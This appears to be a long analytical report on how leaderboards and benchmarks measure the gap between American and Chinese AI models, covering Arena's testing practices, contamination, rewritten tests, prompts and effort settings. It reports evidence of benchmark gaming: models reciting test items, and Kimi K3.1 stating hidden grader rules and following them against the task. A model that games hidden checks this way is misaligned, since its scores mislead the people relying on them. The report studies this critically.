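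Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, because the best score is partly luck, as with the effort settings in Epoch AI's index. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between those.

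They also reported that Arena treated developers unequally. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the most for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. More contests give a developer more examples of what Arena's users ask. Those examples are useful because requests recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

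To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

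The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly, which suggests that the model learned to handle Arena's style of request and little else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warned that developers would tune their models to the votes and conversations that Arena releases.

Finally, the study found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, while the mix of prompts changes. English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the final order of the others.

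These practices could affect the gap between the countries, since the heaviest private testers were American and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the study didn't measure an effect on that gap, and its data end almost a year before Stanford's figure.

### Arena's reply, and the rules since

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as it had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025.

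The two sides gave very different estimates of how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, since more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

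That estimate is plausible if luck is the only factor. After 3,000 votes a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high on average. Once the model has 30,000 votes, the first 3,000 are a tenth of the total, so the inflation falls to about a point. This kind of luck can't explain much of a 39-point gap between models with many votes.

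However, versions of a model usually differ. A developer that tests 27 and releases the one voters like best gains an advantage on Arena that new votes won't remove. LMArena considers such testing good because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if the goal is to please Arena's voters, but the testing makes the rating a less reliable guide to anything else.

LMArena also correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals, so their 17-point difference was ordinary noise, but this doesn't answer the criticism that a developer could publish the luckier result. Another dispute, over the open models' share, was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and said the study had put it at 8.8%. The study's figures were 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights only, or nearly 39% in total.

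Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the released model has enough new votes. The same month it started removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score on the board before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings, although those models' developers can still get more data.

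Arena has not accepted the main demand of Singh and colleagues, which was to publish every score, including those of private versions. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model.

A newer rule could particularly affect Chinese models. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), required models to be available to the public. The current policy requires them to be available to the global public, so a closed model that its developer offers only in China can't appear.

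### The text and coding boards in 2026

In November the gap on the text board was again 39 points. These are the leading models from several companies, with Arena's intervals and rank ranges.

| Developer | Country | Best rating | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | US | 1526 ± 10 | 1–3 |
| Meta | US | 1511 ± 6 | 1–8 |
| Anthropic | US | 1507 ± 6 | 3–10 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | China | 1487 ± 4 | 11–32 |
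| OpenAI | US | 1485 ± 4 | 13–34 |
| Alibaba | China | 1484 ± 5 | 13–38 |
| Z.ai | China | 1482 ± 5 | 15–47 |

If the errors are independent, Google's model leads Kimi K3 by 39 ± 11 points, so it should win 54% to 57% of the votes between them. Stanford's method would now give a gap of 2.6% instead of 2.7%, only because both ratings are higher. In November, ByteDance's best model was rated 1456 ± 3, so the model behind Stanford's figure had either lost points or left the leaderboard by then.

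The lag in months is again longer than "effectively closed" suggests. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has about the same rating as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which joined the board eight months earlier, in November 2025, and had 1486 ± 4 in March. The lag is five months if we count from February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly above that level.

Gaps on the coding board, where voters compare working web pages and applications, have been wider. On 12 February Arena (2026) rated Anthropic's best model at 1567 ± 17 and the best Chinese one, from Z.ai, at 1449 ± 16. That lead of 118 ± 23 points means Anthropic's model would win about 66% of votes between the two. The margins of error are wide because each model had only about 1,600 votes.

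By 19 June the gap had halved. Arena (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 1654 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 1593, so the American model should have won about 59% of the votes between them. Arena gave no confidence intervals for these scores. The list includes only the best model at each price, so no model with a listed price below Fable 5's scored higher than GLM-5.2. The order can change quickly, and in July Kimi K3 took first place on a web-development leaderboard.

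The gaps may be wider partly because faults are easier to see. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, voters still get applications with errors. Someone who asks for a web page can tell at once if a button does nothing, but can easily miss a false statement in a fluent answer.

### What votes capture and what they miss

Votes can reflect qualities that an answer key can't measure, such as clear explanation, suitable tone, and whether the model understood a vague question. The requests come from real users and keep changing, so a developer can't just train a model to memorise the answers. They also come in many languages. Singh and colleagues found that 43.5% of prompts in January 2025 were not in English, though only 6.2% were in Chinese.

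Arena's users still aren't typical of everyone who uses these models. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented, and that in one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. A Chinese audience might also vote differently. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site aimed at Chinese users.

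The larger problem is that many requests are so easy that strong models answer them about equally well. When Arena introduced a board for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of Arena's prompts qualified, and it found that those prompts showed clearer differences between models. On the general text board of 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, then two weeks old, scored 1502 points and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 1503, although Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on its index. Either nine months of progress didn't improve everyday chat, or voters couldn't see the improvement.

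OpenAI's results show how this can change a comparison between countries. GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 11 points on Artificial Analysis's October index. Astra had been on Arena's text board since September, but on the November board no OpenAI model was rated above Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 1485 points.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that boards like Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. This claim is too strong for the coding board, where voters can try out the result, but it fits the text board better, since few voters will check a long answer line by line. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate board for models that work as agents. It uses signs from users' behaviour, such as whether they download the result or have to ask again, rather than votes alone.

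## Public and private tests: how contamination changes the measured gap

Arena's users write new requests every day, but most other benchmarks have fixed items. Once those items are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. If this contamination affects Chinese models more than American ones, public tests make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. In 2026, open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, were nearly twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones, and contamination is one possible reason.

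### Four kinds of contamination

People use the word for four different things, and keeping a test private doesn't prevent all of them.

| What happens | Example | Does a private test prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data include the test's own items | A website copies the questions and answers, and a developer trains on the page | Yes, if the items never leave the evaluator |
| The training data include reworded or translated items | A forum post sets the same programming problem in other words | Mostly, unless the evaluator adapted the items from public ones |
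| The developer trains on tasks of the same kind | A company generates thousands of puzzles in the benchmark's format | No |
| The developer chooses among model versions by their benchmark scores | A company builds ten versions and releases the one that scores best | Partly |

Training on similar tasks is the hardest to prevent, because a developer needs only a description of the benchmark and a few sample items to make more like them. Some people wouldn't call this contamination, since the model learns a skill. The resulting score misleads only if that skill is of little use outside the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of recent Chinese models, calls training on similar tasks "benchmaxxing" and training on the test's own items "benchleaking".

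A developer can't run a private test itself, but it may be able to submit several versions of a model to the evaluator, as on Arena. It can also learn from the published score of each release.

How private a test stays also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer or its cloud partner, the company could keep the questions, though the answers stay secret. An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, as CAISI did, reveals nothing to the developer. In this respect, private tests are more exposed to the leading American companies than to the Chinese ones.

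### How researchers detect it

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. The training data for Olmo 3, an American model, is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 GB of it for reworded versions of test items. They used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then had a language model judge the closest matches. A match counted if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item.

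Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter their data by looking for shared strings of text, which misses most rewording. No single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

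To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo further on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but it did not rise on a related test. When duplicates made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

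Holding back half of a public benchmark therefore gives only limited protection, because training on the public half can also raise the score on the hidden half. The effect varies, though. Training on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic raised the score on the unseen half by only 6.5 points. The evidence that the gains don't carry over to related tests is also weakened by Olmo's close-to-chance score on the related test for MuSR.

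For most models, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. They can check whether it assigns test questions unusually high probability or can complete a question from its first half, but either may happen with questions it has never seen. They can also compare its results on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models did far worse on CodeForces problems published after their cutoffs. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) similarly compares models with different training cutoffs, using questions that stayed private until publication.

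*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict newly published text, instead of having them answer questions. This requires the probability that a model assigns to each piece of the text. Providers of closed models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so the method is little help in comparing the best Chinese and American models.

### Seventeen benchmarks, eight of them private

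*How far behind are open models?* has the best-known estimate of how the gap differs between public and private tests. It covers 8 private and 9 public benchmarks and yields about 110 data points. For most benchmarks it sets a threshold at every 5% of the score: 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. At each threshold s,

lag(s) = date when an open-weight model first reached s − date when a closed model first reached s.

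OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, giving a lag of 4.3 months for each. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds of one benchmark, the study counts the pair once. It also drops a data point if a model not tested on the benchmark would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the lag substantially. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first round of these judgements, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to keep a point it had rejected.

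The study then plots each lag at the release date of the open-weight model and draws a smooth curve through the points, one for private tests and one for public. The curves show how old the closed models were when open-weight models caught up with them. They can't be used to measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones, because that hasn't happened yet.

Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. Both lags were smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and have grown since. The results for Chinese open-weight models alone are almost the same as for all open-weight models from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese models were clearly further behind.

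The method can make a model's lag look longer than it is. Suppose closed models pass 10% in January and 15% in April, and no open-weight model passes either mark until November, when one scores 16%. The study would record lags of ten and seven months, although the new model is level with a closed model from April. This happened with Kimi K2.5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where one of its data points is a lag of about ten months. The researchers agreed that the model itself was less far behind, but they count such points because the gap at the lower threshold did last that long.

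### Is the difference due to contamination?

The midpoints of the two ranges are nine months and five months, a difference of about four months. Contamination could produce such a difference if it raised the public scores of open-weight models more than those of closed models, but so could several other factors.

One possible explanation is hosting. An evaluator with secret questions can't safely send them to a Chinese developer's own service, so it often uses another company that promises not to store them. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, and so does the research organisation METR for its tests of how long a task a model can complete. If the host runs the model badly, the score falls and the lag on private tests looks longer than it is. The score would have to fall a lot to explain the full four months, which is nearly 5 points on Epoch AI's index at the frontier's recent pace. Near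 the middle of the scale, that equals about 9 percentage points on WeirdML and about 24 on ARC-AGI, both private tests.

The private and public tests also measure different skills. The private ones include abstract puzzles, research mathematics and METR's long tasks, while many of the public ones are exam questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. If open-weight models are weaker at the skills in the private tests for another reason, such as less computing power for training, they will lag further on those tests even without contamination. The study can't separate the two explanations, because all three benchmarks in its reasoning category are private. Other results suggest that the skills tested matter a lot. CAISI's widest gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro was on a public hacking test, not the unpublished PortBench, and two public tests produced more than half of Artificial Analysis's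 October gap.

Missing models also distort the measured lag, though less obviously. If nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, the study records the crossing too late and overstates the lag. If the missing model is closed, the study understates the lag. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so an overstated lag is more likely. The problem is probably worse on private tests, since outsiders can submit results to some public leaderboards but can't run a secret test themselves.

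Luck biases the results in the same direction. The first model to reach a threshold has often scored above its true ability by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse. The more models a group enters, the sooner one of them reaches the threshold by luck, which favours the closed group. This lengthens the measured lag on both public and private tests. It would widen the difference between the two lags only if private tests are noisier or cover a more one-sided set of models.

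The developers of closed American models had also seen parts of some private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and evaluators have sent ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through their developers' services. If this contaminated the tests and raised the American models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds early and the lag measured on private tests is too long.

Finally, many scores on public tests come from the models' own developers, including most of those for GSM8K and MMLU and the open-weight results on Humanity's Last Exam. If developers of open-weight models chose test settings that raised their scores more than other developers' settings did, public tests understate the lag, even if no model had trained on the questions.

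All of these would widen the difference or leave it unchanged, so four months is more likely to overstate the effect of leaked items than to understate it. A cleaner comparison would use only tests that one independent evaluator ran in the same way for every model. Three public tests (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three private ones (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's) meet that condition, but they still measure different skills.

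The real gap may be larger than the lag on private tests, because training on similar tasks can raise scores on those tests too. The researchers suspect that open-weight models are even further behind on real work, because large closed laboratories have more business customers and more varied data, but they call this speculation.

### Rewritten tests and recited answers

A better way to isolate contamination is to write new items that closely resemble the old ones. If a model does much worse on new items that are equally hard, it has probably seen the old ones or been trained specifically for them. GSM1k did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to White and colleagues, the results gave evidence that several models had adapted too closely to the original.

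*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found more direct evidence in base models, which have had only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they are given. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

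| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | GPQA items recited | Average score on 20 tests | With recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

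ERNIE drops from first place to last. The last column understates ability, since a model might have solved some recited items anyway. For example, ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, falls from 100% to under 4%, which can't be its real level. The check can also miss contamination, because a model may have trained on an item without being able to recite it.

The results vary too much to support a general claim that Chinese models are contaminated. DeepSeek and Tencent lose less than 2 points each. Several of the main estimates of the gap between the countries use DeepSeek's models, and none uses an ERNIE model. The study can't show whether Chinese models are more contaminated than American ones, because the best American models are closed and outsiders can't run the same check on their base versions.

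Contamination can also enter later in training, and the evidence for this concerns Kimi K3.1. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades each task with hidden checks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats work by Schaeffer and Räuker, who found that in 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these checks as if they were in its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they changed a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

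In the repeat study, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66.

Some of these could be good guesses. In one task, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and it named the four vocal ranges that the hidden check used, but standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass are in many textbooks. Guessing is a weaker explanation for why the two Kimi models differ and why the model kept to a rule that the task contradicts.

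The effect on the overall gap is probably modest. If Kimi K3.1 Pro passed all nine of those tasks only because of prior exposure to the hidden rules, its Terminal-Bench score would be about 14 percentage points too high. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the Artificial Analysis index, so correcting the score would widen the overall gap from 12 points to 13.4. The effect could be larger if such exposure also helped on tasks where the model's output didn't reveal it.

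*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 76% to 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 84% to 68%. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder. The repeat included no American models, and if their scores fell by as much, the gap would stay the same.

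DeepSWE itself began as a fresh test. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public software projects involved. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, the US model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28% ± 4, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which came out about two months later, scored 24% ± 2. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 8%, 20 points behind Opus 4.6. On CAISI's run of the older public test SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek had been 5 points behind. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek on DeepSWE, at 10%.

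Contamination or narrow training could explain DeepSeek's drop, but so could DeepSWE's longer and harder tasks. Kimi K2.6's result is evidence that Chinese models do not generally collapse on new problems. Gemini's result shows that a leading American model can also do badly on them.

There is less evidence from other fields. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio reported that its own tests put Kimi K3 close to Claude Opus 4.6, well below what Kimi K3's coding scores suggested. The company took this as a sign of training for benchmarks, and noted that the model kept referring to a "grader" even when there was none. But Opus 4.6 was only about five months old at the time, which is close to Kimi K3's lag of just over four months on Epoch AI's index. The biology results are therefore weak evidence that benchmarks in general overstate its ability.

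### LiveBench: replacing the questions

LiveBench changes its questions to limit contamination. White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of them each month, so that the whole set would be new about every six months. They withhold new questions for a month, so about a sixth of the test is private at any time. They choose what to replace mainly by age and by how easy the task has become.

The questions either draw on recent material, such as mathematics competitions, news articles and film plots, or are harder versions of questions from older tests. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. White and colleagues had found that language models were unreliable at judging answers to difficult problems. When GPT-4-Turbo marked answers to mathematics and logic questions without an answer key, it was wrong about 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the task and whose answers it was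 marking.

The final score is an average of averages. Each question is worth 0 to 1, a task's score is the average of its questions, a category's score is the average of its tasks, and the overall score is the average of the categories. With K categories,

score = (100 / K) × (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K),

where each C is a category's average, from 0 to 1. The original version had six categories. Coding had two tasks and instruction following had four, so each coding task counted for a twelfth of the total and each instruction task for a twenty-fourth. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims of record results, describes a larger version with 21 datasets in seven categories.

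In the first updates, the models' ranking hardly changed from one version to the next (correlation above 0.997), and average scores fell by about 1.2%. This shows that the new questions measured much the same thing as the old ones. It is weak evidence about contamination, because the comparison used models that were already on the leaderboard.

Replacing questions also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on the same kinds of task. White and colleagues note that many LiveBench tasks are synthetic, so new questions are quick to make. A developer can make similar questions for training just as quickly. Five-sixths of the questions are public at any time, so a new model may have seen questions that older models on the same leaderboard had not.

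LiveBench also has a commercial sponsor, the American AI company Abacus.AI, where several of the benchmark's creators worked. Outsiders can check LiveBench's code, public questions and model answers.

### Bloomberg's 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 9% in May and 3% by October. The Next Web's July article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives a figure of 6% for June and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months.

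The October figure comes from the two models' LiveBench scores, 83.4 and 81.1, which differ by 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. The earlier figures probably also come from LiveBench scores, since the July article discusses LiveBench's ranking too, but the article doesn't show how Bloomberg calculated the 6%.

Unlike Stanford's 2.7%, this percentage comes from a scale with a real zero, since a LiveBench score of 0 means that a model got nothing right. It therefore means that DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer marks than Anthropic's. The same result can also be described as DeepSeek's model losing 14% more marks (18.9 out of 100 instead of 16.6), which makes the gap sound much larger.

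A percentage gap of this kind also tends to shrink as a test approaches saturation. Suppose the leader scores 60% and the follower 51%, a gap of 15% of the leader's score. If both triple their odds of getting a question right, and the questions are equally hard, they score about 82% and 76%, and the gap falls to 7%. LiveBench's creators aimed for the top models to succeed on roughly 30% to 70% of each task, and the best model in their paper scored 64.7. By October 2026 the best score was well above that range, and the top six models, with DeepSeek's in sixth place, were within 2.3 points of each other.

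Part of the fall from 15% to 3% may therefore come from the test running out of difficult questions. LiveBench's updates could have raised or lowered the figure. If LiveBench kept to its planned schedule, it replaced all of its questions between the first estimate and the last.

The series also follows only the best model from each country. Just three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst who made the estimate, said DeepSeek's model was comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI but warned that such rankings keep changing. Bloomberg's calculation would give a gap of 45% if applied to the two companies' scores on Artificial Analysis's October index, 32 and 58.

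## Prompts, language, settings and hosting: how the same model gets different scores

A model's score can change even if the model and the questions stay the same, because the evaluator also chooses the prompt, the effort setting, the harness, the computers that run the model and the language of the test. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that scores on the three mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

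The prompt tells the model to format its response as an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence level, but gives no mathematical advice. It still raised scores by more than the differences between leading models on these tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 with the prompt | GLM-5.2 without it (approximate) | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 98.6 | 89–94 | 97.1–100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 86–91 | 96.4–97.7 |
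| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 88–93 | 95.0–98.7 |

The last column covers Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 came second of the five on SMT 2025 and third on OTIS-AIME-2025. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have come last on all three tests. On the eight tests that both models took, its average lead of 1.5 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro would have become a deficit of 0.4 to 2.3 points.

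CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt, but they had little to gain from it, since each already scored 95% or more. CAISI also doesn't explain why the prompt helps. The prompt may make the final answer easier to find and mark, in which case the model was solving the problems either way.

### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts, without worked examples, so that developers can't raise their scores by supplying a better prompt and other people can repeat the test. But the same prompt may suit one model better than another. Some settings do vary between models. Artificial Analysis normally sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to 0.6 for reasoning models, but it uses a different value if the developer recommends one. It also lets each reasoning model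 produce the longest output its developer allows.

Testing each model with its best prompt comes closer to showing what the model can do. But evaluators may keep adjusting the setup until the score goes up, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns about customised harnesses. The score then depends partly on how much effort evaluators put into raising it, and ordinary users may never find the prompt that produced it.

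A compromise is to put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) applied the same five prompting methods to six models on seven benchmarks. The best method for each model raised its average score by about 6 points over a common fixed prompt. The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the gap between the top two fell from 6 points to 3.

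Some of those changes in ranking are weak evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a general reasoning test, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 points behind, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers also picked the best method by its score on the test itself, so some of the gain is luck.

Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step. Once a prompt did that, automatic searches for better instructions and examples added only 0.1 points on average. Reasoning models already work step by step, so they gain less from being told to. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the study, gained 2.3 points, the least of the six models, while the small Chinese model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6.

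### How much wording matters now

Early studies found much larger effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) tested different prompt formats on 53 tasks, with changes as small as a space or a separator. For Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, the gap between the best and worst formats was 17 points on the median task and 88 points on the most affected one. For GPT-3.5, the gaps were 6 and 56 points. Research from 2024 also found that rewording prompts could change how models ranked.

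Much of this instability came from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and graded the answers in two ways. The older method either used fixed rules to match the model's text to the answer key or compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. The newer method used a second language model to check whether the answer meant the same as the key.

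On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the older grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the newer grading, which used a language model, the standard deviation was half a point. The correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful rule-based grader for mathematics was about as stable as the language model, so good rules can also keep scores stable across prompts.

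Tests of recent reasoning models mostly find that the prompt has only a small effect on scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts. One asked only for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third demanded a single letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the prompts, and the biggest change among the six large models was 0.8 points. GPT-5 came first and Kimi K2 Thinking fifth with every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 swapped places, but they were always within a point of each other.

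The large models scored between 93% and 99%, which left little room for a prompt to help. The two small models in the study had more room to improve, with scores around 60%, but their results changed by 1.5 points or less.

*CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, similarly found that rewriting the questions barely changed the accuracy of any of the newer models it tested. When a model had to solve both versions of a problem to get credit, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.76% lower than on the original wording. The scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash fell more, so some of their correct answers depended on the wording.

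Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers with little effect on the ranking. In *HALLMARK* (2026), four models checked citations under four versions of the instructions. Switching from the default wording changed 17% of the verdicts, but the order of the models stayed the same except when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were 0.1 points apart. DeepSeek-V3.2, the only Chinese model, remained third.

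Sometimes the prompt changes a model's score a lot. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on legal classification tasks, using a standard prompt with worked examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. With a simpler prompt and no examples, GPT-5.4 got 143 out of 154 items (93%) right on one task. The original results alone would have made GPT-5.4 look far worse at legal work than the Claude models.

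*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also found that frontier models are still sensitive to the form of a question. These are the largest falls in accuracy for each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
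| Extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The largest drops in score come from damaged text, which matters to people who type carelessly but not much to a ranking, since evaluators don't put typos in their questions. GPT-5's results also come from a setting at which it hardly reasons. Among six open-weight models, a single change altered their order in 63% of cases, though one swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count. That figure doesn't cover Claude or GPT-5.

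Worst-case scores can exaggerate the effect of wording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reworded problems in an average of 20 ways each and tested eight open-weight models of up to 34 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93% on the original wording of GSM8K's mathematics problems. Its worst-case score, which counts a problem only if the model solved every version, was 38%. But a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all of them only 36% of the time. Phi-4 could therefore have a worst-case score of 38% and still score around 95% on any one version of the whole test.

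For current reasoning models, a sensible change to a prompt's wording usually moves a score by about a point. That could reverse Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on the October index, but it couldn't explain the 12-point gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The larger risk is a mismatch between one model and one required format, as with GPT-5.4 on the legal tasks.

### Effort settings and cost

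The effort setting can matter much more than the wording of the prompt. On the law school questions, turning off the reasoning phase lowered the score of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 by up to 8 points, ten times the largest effect of the prompt. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its max setting than at its low one. The October revision of the index widened the gap between low and max from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

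A ranking at max effort compares models at the highest effort setting each developer allows. Each developer sets its own limit, so "max" doesn't mean the same amount of computing, time or money at every company. Among the ten highest-scoring models Artificial Analysis listed in October, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
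|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |

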